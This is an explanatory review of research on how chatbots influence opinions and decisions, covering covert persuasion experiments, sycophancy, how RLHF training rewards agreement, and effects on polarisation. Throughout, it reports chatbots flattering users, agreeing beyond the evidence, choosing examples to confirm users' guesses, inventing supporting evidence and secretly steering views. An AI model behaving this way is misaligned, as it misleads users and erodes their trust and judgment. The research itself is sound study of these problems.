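A chatbot can influence people without changing which facts it gives them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, all designed to give the same accurate budget information. One encouraged people to favour cuts that would free money for schools and healthcare, another presented a strong military as good for economic stability, and the third was neutral.

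Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8. The average fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured more spending. The first two changes did not differ significantly, so the chatbot that favoured more spending had the clearest effect.

For some people, the attempt to persuade them strengthened the view it was supposed to weaken, which Wise and colleagues call a backfire effect. This seemed to depend more on a clash of values than on how extreme people's views were. After reading what people wrote, the researchers classed 32 of the 62 liberals who faced the pro-spending chatbot as entrenched. Several of them argued passionately, including one who told the chatbot to make love, not war.

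In the ratings, however, only seven of these 62 liberals (11%) lowered their preferred spending, while 23 raised it. Among liberals who talked with the neutral chatbot, 9 of 68 (13%) lowered it. So pushing liberals to support more spending didn't make them more likely to lower their preferred level. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their preferred spending after talking with the chatbot that favoured cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

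Arguing back and keeping one's position is resistance, which may be reasonable and doesn't show that the chatbot made the position more extreme. However, some of the liberals were already at the bottom of the scale, so their ratings couldn't show any hardening. The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because of connection errors, unfinished surveys or conversations that were too short. The people the chatbot annoyed most could be among them.

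### Paid conversations and ordinary ones

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. In ordinary life, people can close a campaign's chatbot after one reply, or ignore it and not be influenced at all. They also hear from the other side.

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary version, while others used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

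The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of secret persuasion moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by one point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The secret persuasion mostly failed because people rarely encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the people using the secretly persuasive version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. They typically saw a few passing remarks, far less than a full argument.

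This is good evidence that experiments with assigned conversations exaggerate a slanted chatbot's effect on the average user. But the experiment doesn't fully reflect ordinary use, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. It also covered only one issue, which the researchers chose partly because it would come up more easily than abortion or immigration.

But the result is much less reassuring about chatbots used as deliberative partners. Someone who opens a chatbot to argue about the bus tax has already chosen the topic and set aside time for it, which removes the main obstacle to secret persuasion. They may also trust it more than a campaign's chatbot, because they expect it to help them think.

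Another part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101, about three times the effect of eight weeks of secret persuasion about basic income.

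## Why chatbots agree with their users and how agreement misleads

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever conclusion the user brings, whereas a campaign's chatbot pushes everyone towards the same one. It may tell a supporter of the bus tax that the tax is a good idea, then tell an opponent that it is a waste of money. Both voters may come away more confident than their reasons justify, even though nobody is steering them.

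### What counts as sycophancy

Agreement or praise is sycophantic only if it goes beyond what the evidence warrants. Without that condition, the term would cover a lot of good behaviour:

- A polite chatbot can still tell a voter that the bus tax has no end date.
- A chatbot that tailors its answers might work out what the tax would cost a household on $30,000 a year, because the voter has mentioned earning that much. This becomes sycophancy if the voter's opinions, rather than their circumstances, determine whether the chatbot calls the tax fair.
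- A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is simply accurate.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only if the user's belief is false. The user may state the belief outright or imply it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. This definition works well for facts but is hard to apply to questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a sales tax is a fair way to pay for buses.

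For questions like that, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures how the chatbot behaves instead. People read a conversation and rate eight statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover three facets of sycophancy.

| Facet | What the chatbot does | Readers' trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supports the user's view and doesn't disagree or question their assumptions | No clear difference |
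| Obsequiousness | Flatters excessively, seems eager to please and tries to get into the user's good graces | Lower |
| Excitement | Seems enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to take part | Higher |

Lena's chatbot flattered her by calling her unusually perceptive. It also agreed with her about the tax without asking why she supported it, which left her reasons untested. Readers tend to distrust the flattery, but the uncritical agreement doesn't seem to bother them.

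The scale distinguishes chatbots instructed to agree and flatter from those instructed to challenge the user. In two samples with 586 readers in total, the agreeable chatbots scored 4.09 and 3.94 on average, while the challenging ones scored 2.70 and 2.92. LLMs can also apply the scale, which makes it practical to use on thousands of conversations.

A high score doesn't prove that the agreement was unwarranted, though, because a chatbot also scores highly when it agrees with a user who is right. One way to check is to give the same chatbot opposite opinions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to agree with either claim, even though they can't both be true.

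### How training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user wrongly says that the bus tax ends after ten years. Training could make the chatbot more likely to go along with this mistake as follows:

1. Raters compare an answer that accepts the ten-year limit with one that corrects it. Most of them don't look it up, and the first answer is more pleasant to read, so 60 out of 100 prefer it.
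2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard version, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Here it is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of going along with the mistake.
3. Developers adjust the LLM to give high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from the original model. Ideally, this multiplies the odds of going along with the mistake by e^(β × 0.41), which is the same as 1.5^β. The number β stands for how hard the developers push for high scores.

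If the original model agreed with the mistake 30% of the time, this would rise to 39% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 5. A fairly small preference among raters can therefore give the chatbot a strong tendency to agree.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let r be an answer's score, and let β be how strongly training favours high scores. Training changes the rate of agreement by the covariance between agreeing and e^(βr) among the original model's answers, divided by the average of e^(βr). Agreement therefore increases if the highest-scoring answers tend to agree with the user. In their experiments, reward models often gave higher scores to answers that agreed, and this predicted which way the chatbots' behaviour would shift.

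Training of this kind makes some of the model's existing answers more common and others rarer, so it has little effect if the original model almost never goes along with the mistake. Sycophancy should therefore be worse on subjects where the model is unsure, probably including a county bus tax. The strength of the training also matters. If a few flattering answers get extremely high scores, strong training can increase agreement even though answers that agree score lower on average.

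Shapira and colleagues propose deducting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising. In the example, a deduction of 0.41 would keep it at 30%. But the deduction leaves the original model's sycophancy in place. Developers would also have to know which of the users' beliefs are false, so the method offers little help with the question of whether the tax is fair.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Batista and Griffiths suggest two other possible causes of sycophancy. A chatbot may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or it may continue in line with the guess because LLMs learn to produce text that fits what came before. If so, better raters wouldn't completely solve the problem.

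### When the chatbot knows its user

A chatbot that remembers its user has more of the user's views to agree with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five LLMs ten personal dilemmas based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster had.

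Sometimes the LLMs also received a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them, similar to a commercial chatbot's memory. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without information about the user | Change with a profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
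| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |

These increases would be hard to defend as tailoring, because the dilemmas stayed the same and whether someone behaved badly in them shouldn't depend on what else they have asked a chatbot about.

Information about the user may not be the whole explanation, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The students' full conversations had a smaller effect on most models, although they raised Llama's rate by 25 points. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised it by 15 points, so some models may become more agreeable just because they have a lot of text to process. The researchers also limited answers to 75 words, which leaves little room for both sympathy and criticism. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, wasn't affected by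 either kind of information, so memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more sycophantic.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. Giving the models a student's conversations did not change the ratings overall. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than when it could infer nothing. This fits what the Princeton audit found about ChatGPT's memory.

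### How chatbots' advice compares with people's

People also tell each other what they want to hear, so it helps to compare chatbots with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying numbers in a preprint with the same title. Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, people affirmed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of answers, and the models did so in about 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

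These percentages include only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The researchers left out about two-thirds of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models', depending on the model, mostly because they were neutral or approved only by implication. With those answers included, people openly disapproved in 19% of cases and the models in only 2% to 7%. Most of the models also approved more often than people did, but the clearest difference is how much less often they disapproved. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and might have been harsher than a friend's.

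Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This shows that they often disagree with the human consensus, but it is weaker evidence that they favour the user. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing verdicts at random would also have favoured about half the posters. A fuller test would include posts where the community sided with the poster, to see whether the models wrongly side against posters just as often.

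The last test used 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, dishonest or irresponsible, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 22% to 71% across models, so some developers have been much better than others at preventing such endorsements.

### What agreement does to people

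Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, in the position of the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and moral or unreasonable and immoral, and to stay polite in both cases.

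Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got agreement and people who got disagreement.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
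| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed. People also trusted the agreeing chatbot more, by 6% to 9%, and were more inclined to use it again.

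A warm tone made no difference to whether people thought they were right. Making chatbots less warm is therefore unlikely to help much if they still take the user's side.

Agreeing chatbots may mislead users partly by leaving out other perspectives. In the real conflicts, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disagreeing one. This omission matters for politics too, because in the Stanford experiments on Socratic questioning, people moderated their views when they considered other perspectives more.

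However, the experiments compared agreement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference could therefore have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people less sure of themselves. In the experiment on real conflicts, that chatbot disapproved of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not which group ended up with the more accurate view. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that agreement misleads, because other people had judged those cases independently.

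### How true examples can support a false belief

A chatbot can mislead people without praising them or saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths explain how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. The user states a guess, the chatbot offers examples that fit it, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the evidence.

Suppose 100 towns introduced a bus tax and bus ridership rose in all of them. Ten are university towns. A voter guesses that the tax works only in university towns and asks a chatbot to name a town where it has worked. The chatbot names a university town.

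If the voter's narrow rule were true, there would be only ten successful towns, and a fair draw would name this one with a probability of 1/10. Under the true, broader rule, there are 100 successful towns, so the probability is 1/100. The example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and a voter who believes the draw was fair should multiply the odds in favour of that rule by ten. A voter who began at even odds would respond like this:

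| Examples given | Voter's confidence in the narrow rule | Chance that fair examples would all have fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Nine times out of ten, a fair draw would have produced a town without a university and immediately refuted the guess. Instead, after three true examples, the voter is almost certain of something false and may vote against a tax that would have worked in their own town.

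The calculation fails because the chatbot chose the examples to fit the guess. It would have named one of the ten university towns whichever rule was true, so the example was equally likely under both rules and shouldn't have changed the odds. Unlike a campaign's chatbot, this one adopted the voter's own view, and the voter didn't know it was doing so.

Someone whose guess is right also becomes more confident. Batista and Griffiths prove that the effects on right and wrong guessers cancel out across the population if people's guesses reflect how likely they think each possibility is. On average, the group gets no closer to the truth, while individuals become surer of whatever they guessed.

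To test this, the researchers had 557 people play a game invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that followed the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

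GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences, with different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also missed the rule, but they became far less sure of their guesses.

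In another group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, but was not told which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

Random examples also worked better than examples chosen to contradict the person's guess, which is a warning for designers of deliberative partners. A chatbot that picks only cases against the user's view is still choosing them based on that view. Someone who guesses "up by two" and then sees 2, 8, 14 might conclude that the numbers go up in equal steps, which is also wrong.

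The experiment's difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in how many people found the rule could be due to chance (p = 0.14). About 16% of people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which may have affected the results. People also have little at stake in a number puzzle, and voters hold their political opinions more firmly than a guess about three numbers, so selected examples may change voters' confidence less.

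### Can people discount flattery?

One could reply that people who expect a chatbot to agree with them won't take its agreement as evidence. In the bus tax example, ignoring the agreement would solve the problem completely, because a voter who knew how the chatbot chose its towns would learn nothing from them and stay at even odds.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this reply with simulations. An ideal Bayesian updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The research responds to cases of people who became convinced of bizarre ideas after long conversations with chatbots, such as Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. But the model applies to any yes-or-no question, such as whether the bus tax would reduce traffic.

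Suppose that it would, and that the user starts at 50%. In each round, the user says "yes" or "no", with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's latest answer, and makes something up if necessary.

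Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. A user who has heard 12 more reports for "no" than for "yes" is therefore over 99% sure of the wrong answer. This can happen because a user who by chance hears more reports for "no" early on starts to lean towards it, says "no" more often, and so hears more evidence for it.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy:

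- With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer. With one that was always sycophantic, half of them did. Even one sycophantic reply in ten made a detectable difference.
- A chatbot that made up evidence at random misled fewer people than a sycophantic one, because its mistakes didn't follow the user's opinion.
- Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence helped, but it still misled some people through what it left out.
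- Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along, were misled far less often. They did worst with moderate sycophancy. When most replies were sycophantic, they noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot.
- For these informed users, a sycophantic chatbot that reported only true evidence was more misleading than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

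The reply is therefore mostly right about ideal users. Probability theory implies that if they start at even odds and understand how the chatbot works, they will become 99% sure of the wrong answer in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

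They also cite an estimate, from tests by Fanous and colleagues, that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. This may overstate the problem, since chatbots in those tests abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, as Batista and Griffiths note.

Real people are a bigger worry because they don't calculate how sycophantic a chatbot is. Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, but others accepted or even liked it.

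Many users may not notice a chatbot's bias toward agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues found that after conversations about real conflicts, 7% of people who had talked with the agreeing chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked with the disagreeing one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't reduce the reply's influence, but that is different from warning them that the AI would take their side.

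Voters could avoid some of the problem by not giving the chatbot an opinion to agree with. They could ask what happened in every town that introduced a bus tax, rather than for examples that fit a theory. They could also present their view as somebody else's, since research that Jain and colleagues cite found that LLMs agree less with a belief when the user doesn't claim it as their own. These precautions may not work with a chatbot that stores past conversations, because it may already have a record of the voter's opinion.

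## Whether chatbots push opinions apart

A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives supporters of the bus tax reasons to support it and opponents reasons to oppose it. If both groups take those reasons at face value, they should move further apart. Experiments have found something like this when researchers told chatbots to agree with people. Ordinary chatbots have pushed people apart much less, and in one large experiment they brought people closer together.

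### Four kinds of distance

Someone who worries that chatbots will polarise people could be worried about any of these:

- Attitude extremity is how far a person's position lies from the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a voter who rates the bus tax at 80 is 30 points from the midpoint, and so is one who rates it at 20.
- Certainty is how sure people are of their position, whatever it is. A voter can be completely sure that the tax deserves a 50.
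- The gap between the two sides is the difference between the average rating of people who lean towards the tax and that of people who lean against it. The sides converge when the gap shrinks and diverge when it grows.
- Affective polarisation is dislike of political opponents as people. One way to measure it is to ask people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100, and subtract. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 scores 45.

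The gap between two groups and the average extremity of their opinions can move in opposite directions. Suppose every supporter of a bus tax rates it at 70 and every opponent at 40, and the groups are the same size. After talking with chatbots, the supporters are at 80 and the opponents at 55. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 25. But supporters are now 30 points from the midpoint of 50 instead of 20, and opponents are 5 points from it instead of 10, so average extremity has risen from 15 to 17.5. Everyone may also have become surer of their position, and the two groups may like each other more or less than before.

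### When chatbots agree about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on issues that divide Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, and a third with one given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

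The sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small next to the nine-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive chatbots produced. But if supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by more than five points.

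The researchers had expected GPT-4o to make people more extreme even without special instructions, but it had no significant effect on how extreme their views were. The results therefore suggest that a more sycophantic chatbot could make people more extreme, but give little reason to think that standard chatbots were already doing so.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. People who talked with a sycophantic chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked with a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

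This fits the other evidence on sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths found that well-chosen examples could mislead people without any praise, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not affect whether people thought they were right. Removing a chatbot's compliments but leaving its one-sided facts would probably make people like it less without reducing its influence on them.

People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for anyone building a deliberative partner. A gun owner, for example, sees a chatbot that gives only the arguments for gun rights as fair, but sees it as an opponent if it adds the missing arguments. Sycophantic conversations also made people more likely to think they were above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

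A balanced chatbot may avoid some of this distrust. Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that people trusted chatbots that always opposed them less than ones that always agreed, but they also trusted balanced chatbots. When participants then had a discussion with another person, agreeable expressions were most common among those whose chatbot had agreed with them (49%), followed by those who had used a balanced chatbot (39%) or an opposing one (31%). Disagreeable expressions were about equally rare in all three groups. There was no sign that being agreed with made people combative, although people who agree more readily may also examine the other person's arguments less.

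### When chatbots agree about decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. About 1,500 Americans each worked on ten problems from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as calculating a taxpayer's bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Most decisions involved real money.

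For each problem, the experiment went like this:

1. Participants read about the problem and said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a lot or towards giving little or nothing.
2. For about a third of the problems, they went straight to their decision. For the rest, they first talked with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, told the chatbot which way they were leaning.
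3. In half of these conversations, the chatbot behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. In the other half, it had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.
4. Participants made their final decision.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up across the 30 problems and had another LLM check which ones the chatbot raised. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning, and on average 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side.

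Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The gap without a chatbot was about one standard deviation, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of it. Both sides moved by similar amounts. Suppose that supporters of the bus tax average 70, opponents average 40 and the standard deviation is 25. The sides would move 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 points closer, with each average shifting by a little under three points. They would still be far apart, with a gap of 24.5 points instead of 30.

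The estimated effect was towards convergence in 25 of the 30 problems, but it was often too small to be sure of, and it was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in ten. By the same standard, opinions diverged in only one problem, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Opinions converged about as much on problems that involved moral concerns as on the others.

Some of the convergence of 0.22 standard deviations may be an artefact of three problems that offered only two choices. If nearly everyone who leans towards "yes" would choose it without the chatbot, then anything that changes people's choices, including confusion, will mostly bring the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three problems with ratings of how sure people were, the convergence across all 30 problems fell to 0.13. But confusion can't be the main explanation,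 because the chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on problems with a correct answer.

Of 249 surveyed experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's opinions apart, and only 10% predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found. Just before making these predictions, they had read an explanation of sycophancy and been asked how sycophantic they expected the chatbot to be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

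Sycophancy still removed nearly all of the convergence, but it didn't cause divergence. With the extra instruction, the chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning, and 77% of its arguments were on the user's side. People who talked with this version ended up about as far apart as people who had no conversation.

After talking with the ordinary chatbot, people were also more confident that they had made the best decision, even as the gap narrowed. Their decisions had improved on problems with a correct answer, which justifies some of the extra confidence. There is no way to check whether their decisions improved on the other problems.

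### How a flatterer can bring people together

The chatbot pulled people away from their leaning even though most of its arguments supported that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the chatbot's information outweighed its slant. Opinions converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more facts, or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. Convergence wasn't related to how long people talked or how many questions the chatbot asked, although Socratic questions did moderate people with extreme opinions in the Stanford experiments. The links between convergence and what the chatbot said are correlations, and people who already had doubts may have drawn more opposing arguments out of it.

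The researchers looked but found no evidence that opposing arguments carried more weight, even though people are less likely to have thought of them. They also found no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to criticism.

They suggest instead that people expect a chatbot to take their side, and that they correct for this. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a supporter rates the bus tax at 70 and an opponent at 40. The chatbot's evidence points to 55, but it shifts its answer towards the user's side. Each user subtracts the slant they expect, then moves their own rating halfway to the corrected figure.

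| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Supporter and opponent hear | After correcting | Final ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 65 and 45 | 55 and 55 | 62.5 and 47.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 75 and 35 | 65 and 45 | 67.5 and 42.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 0 | 75 and 35 | 75 and 35 | 72.5 and 37.5 | 35 |

The gap between users' opinions starts at 30. It halves if users know exactly how slanted the chatbot is, but shrinks much less if the chatbot is more slanted than they expect. This matches the effect of the extra instruction in the experiment. If users expect no slant at all, a very sycophantic chatbot widens the gap.

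There is some evidence for this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew that chatbots tend to agree with users. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may just have paid more attention. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which seems inconsistent with people correcting for the bias. They could be discounting a chatbot's agreement out of habit, without thinking of it as bias, but nobody has shown this.

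Convergence isn't necessarily an improvement either. When a problem has no correct answer, both groups may be drifting towards whatever the chatbot presents as normal. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment.

### Do people want more flattery?

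If extra sycophancy undoes convergence, chatbots' effect on opinion depends heavily on whether companies make them more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024. But the test covered only a model's first reply, with no information about the user, and Jain and colleagues found that some models become much more agreeable when they have a profile of the user.

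Users didn't seem to want more sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they don't suggest that more flattery would help a company win users.

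This may be consistent with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, because their participants preferred agreement to contradiction, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an extremely agreeable one. Perhaps people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. If so, there is little commercial pressure to make chatbots either more sycophantic or more challenging.

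Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants didn't favour using chatbots for the problems where chatbots produced less convergence. Before each conversation, they asked participants whether they would rather talk with a chatbot about that problem or a later one. Participants wanted help most with complex problems and ones that had a correct answer, and less with moral ones.

### Why the two experiments differ

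The results are easier to reconcile when they are side by side.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree | Chatbot told to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues: political opinions, compared with a chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme and more certain | Less extreme and less certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: decisions, compared with no chat | Opposite sides closer together | No clear change in the gap | Not tested |

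In both experiments, a chatbot instructed to agree polarised people more than an ordinary one did. The ordinary chatbot left political opinions roughly as extreme as before in one experiment and brought decisions closer together in the other. Hewitt and colleagues also found that ordinary chatbots barely changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

The most likely reason is what people already knew and believed before the conversation. Many Americans have heard the main facts about gun control for years, and their position may be part of their identity. People are unlikely to have a long-held view on how to divide a contest prize between strangers, so a few new considerations can sway them. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm on topics tied to people's identity. Opinions converged no less on their moral problems, which suggests that values alone don't prevent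 convergence, but none of those problems required anyone to side against their own party.

Stakes may also matter. Participants lost nothing by rating gun control carelessly on a survey, but a careless investment decision or tax calculation could cost them money, so they had more reason to be accurate on the financial tasks. Voting is somewhere in between, since the outcome of an election matters but a single vote almost never decides it.

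The comparison groups also differ. One control group chatted with a chatbot about pets, which rules out some effects of merely using one. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group had no conversation, so it also had a few minutes less to think. Extra thinking time probably isn't the main explanation, because longer conversations didn't produce more convergence. Since one experiment measured extremity and the other measured the gap between sides, their different results could both be correct, as with the voters who ended up at 80 and 55.

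An experiment that used the same chatbots and measures for both gun control and investment decisions could separate these explanations. The bus tax seems closer to the investment decision. Most voters have only just heard of it and have something to learn, so an ordinary chatbot might well bring their opinions closer together. That could change if the parties took sides and voters' positions on the tax became another way to show which party they belong to.

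### Feelings about the other side

People can come to dislike each other less without agreeing more. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then discussed the issue with a chatbot that represented their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. For instance, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk with a chatbot that spoke as a Republican and also opposed them.

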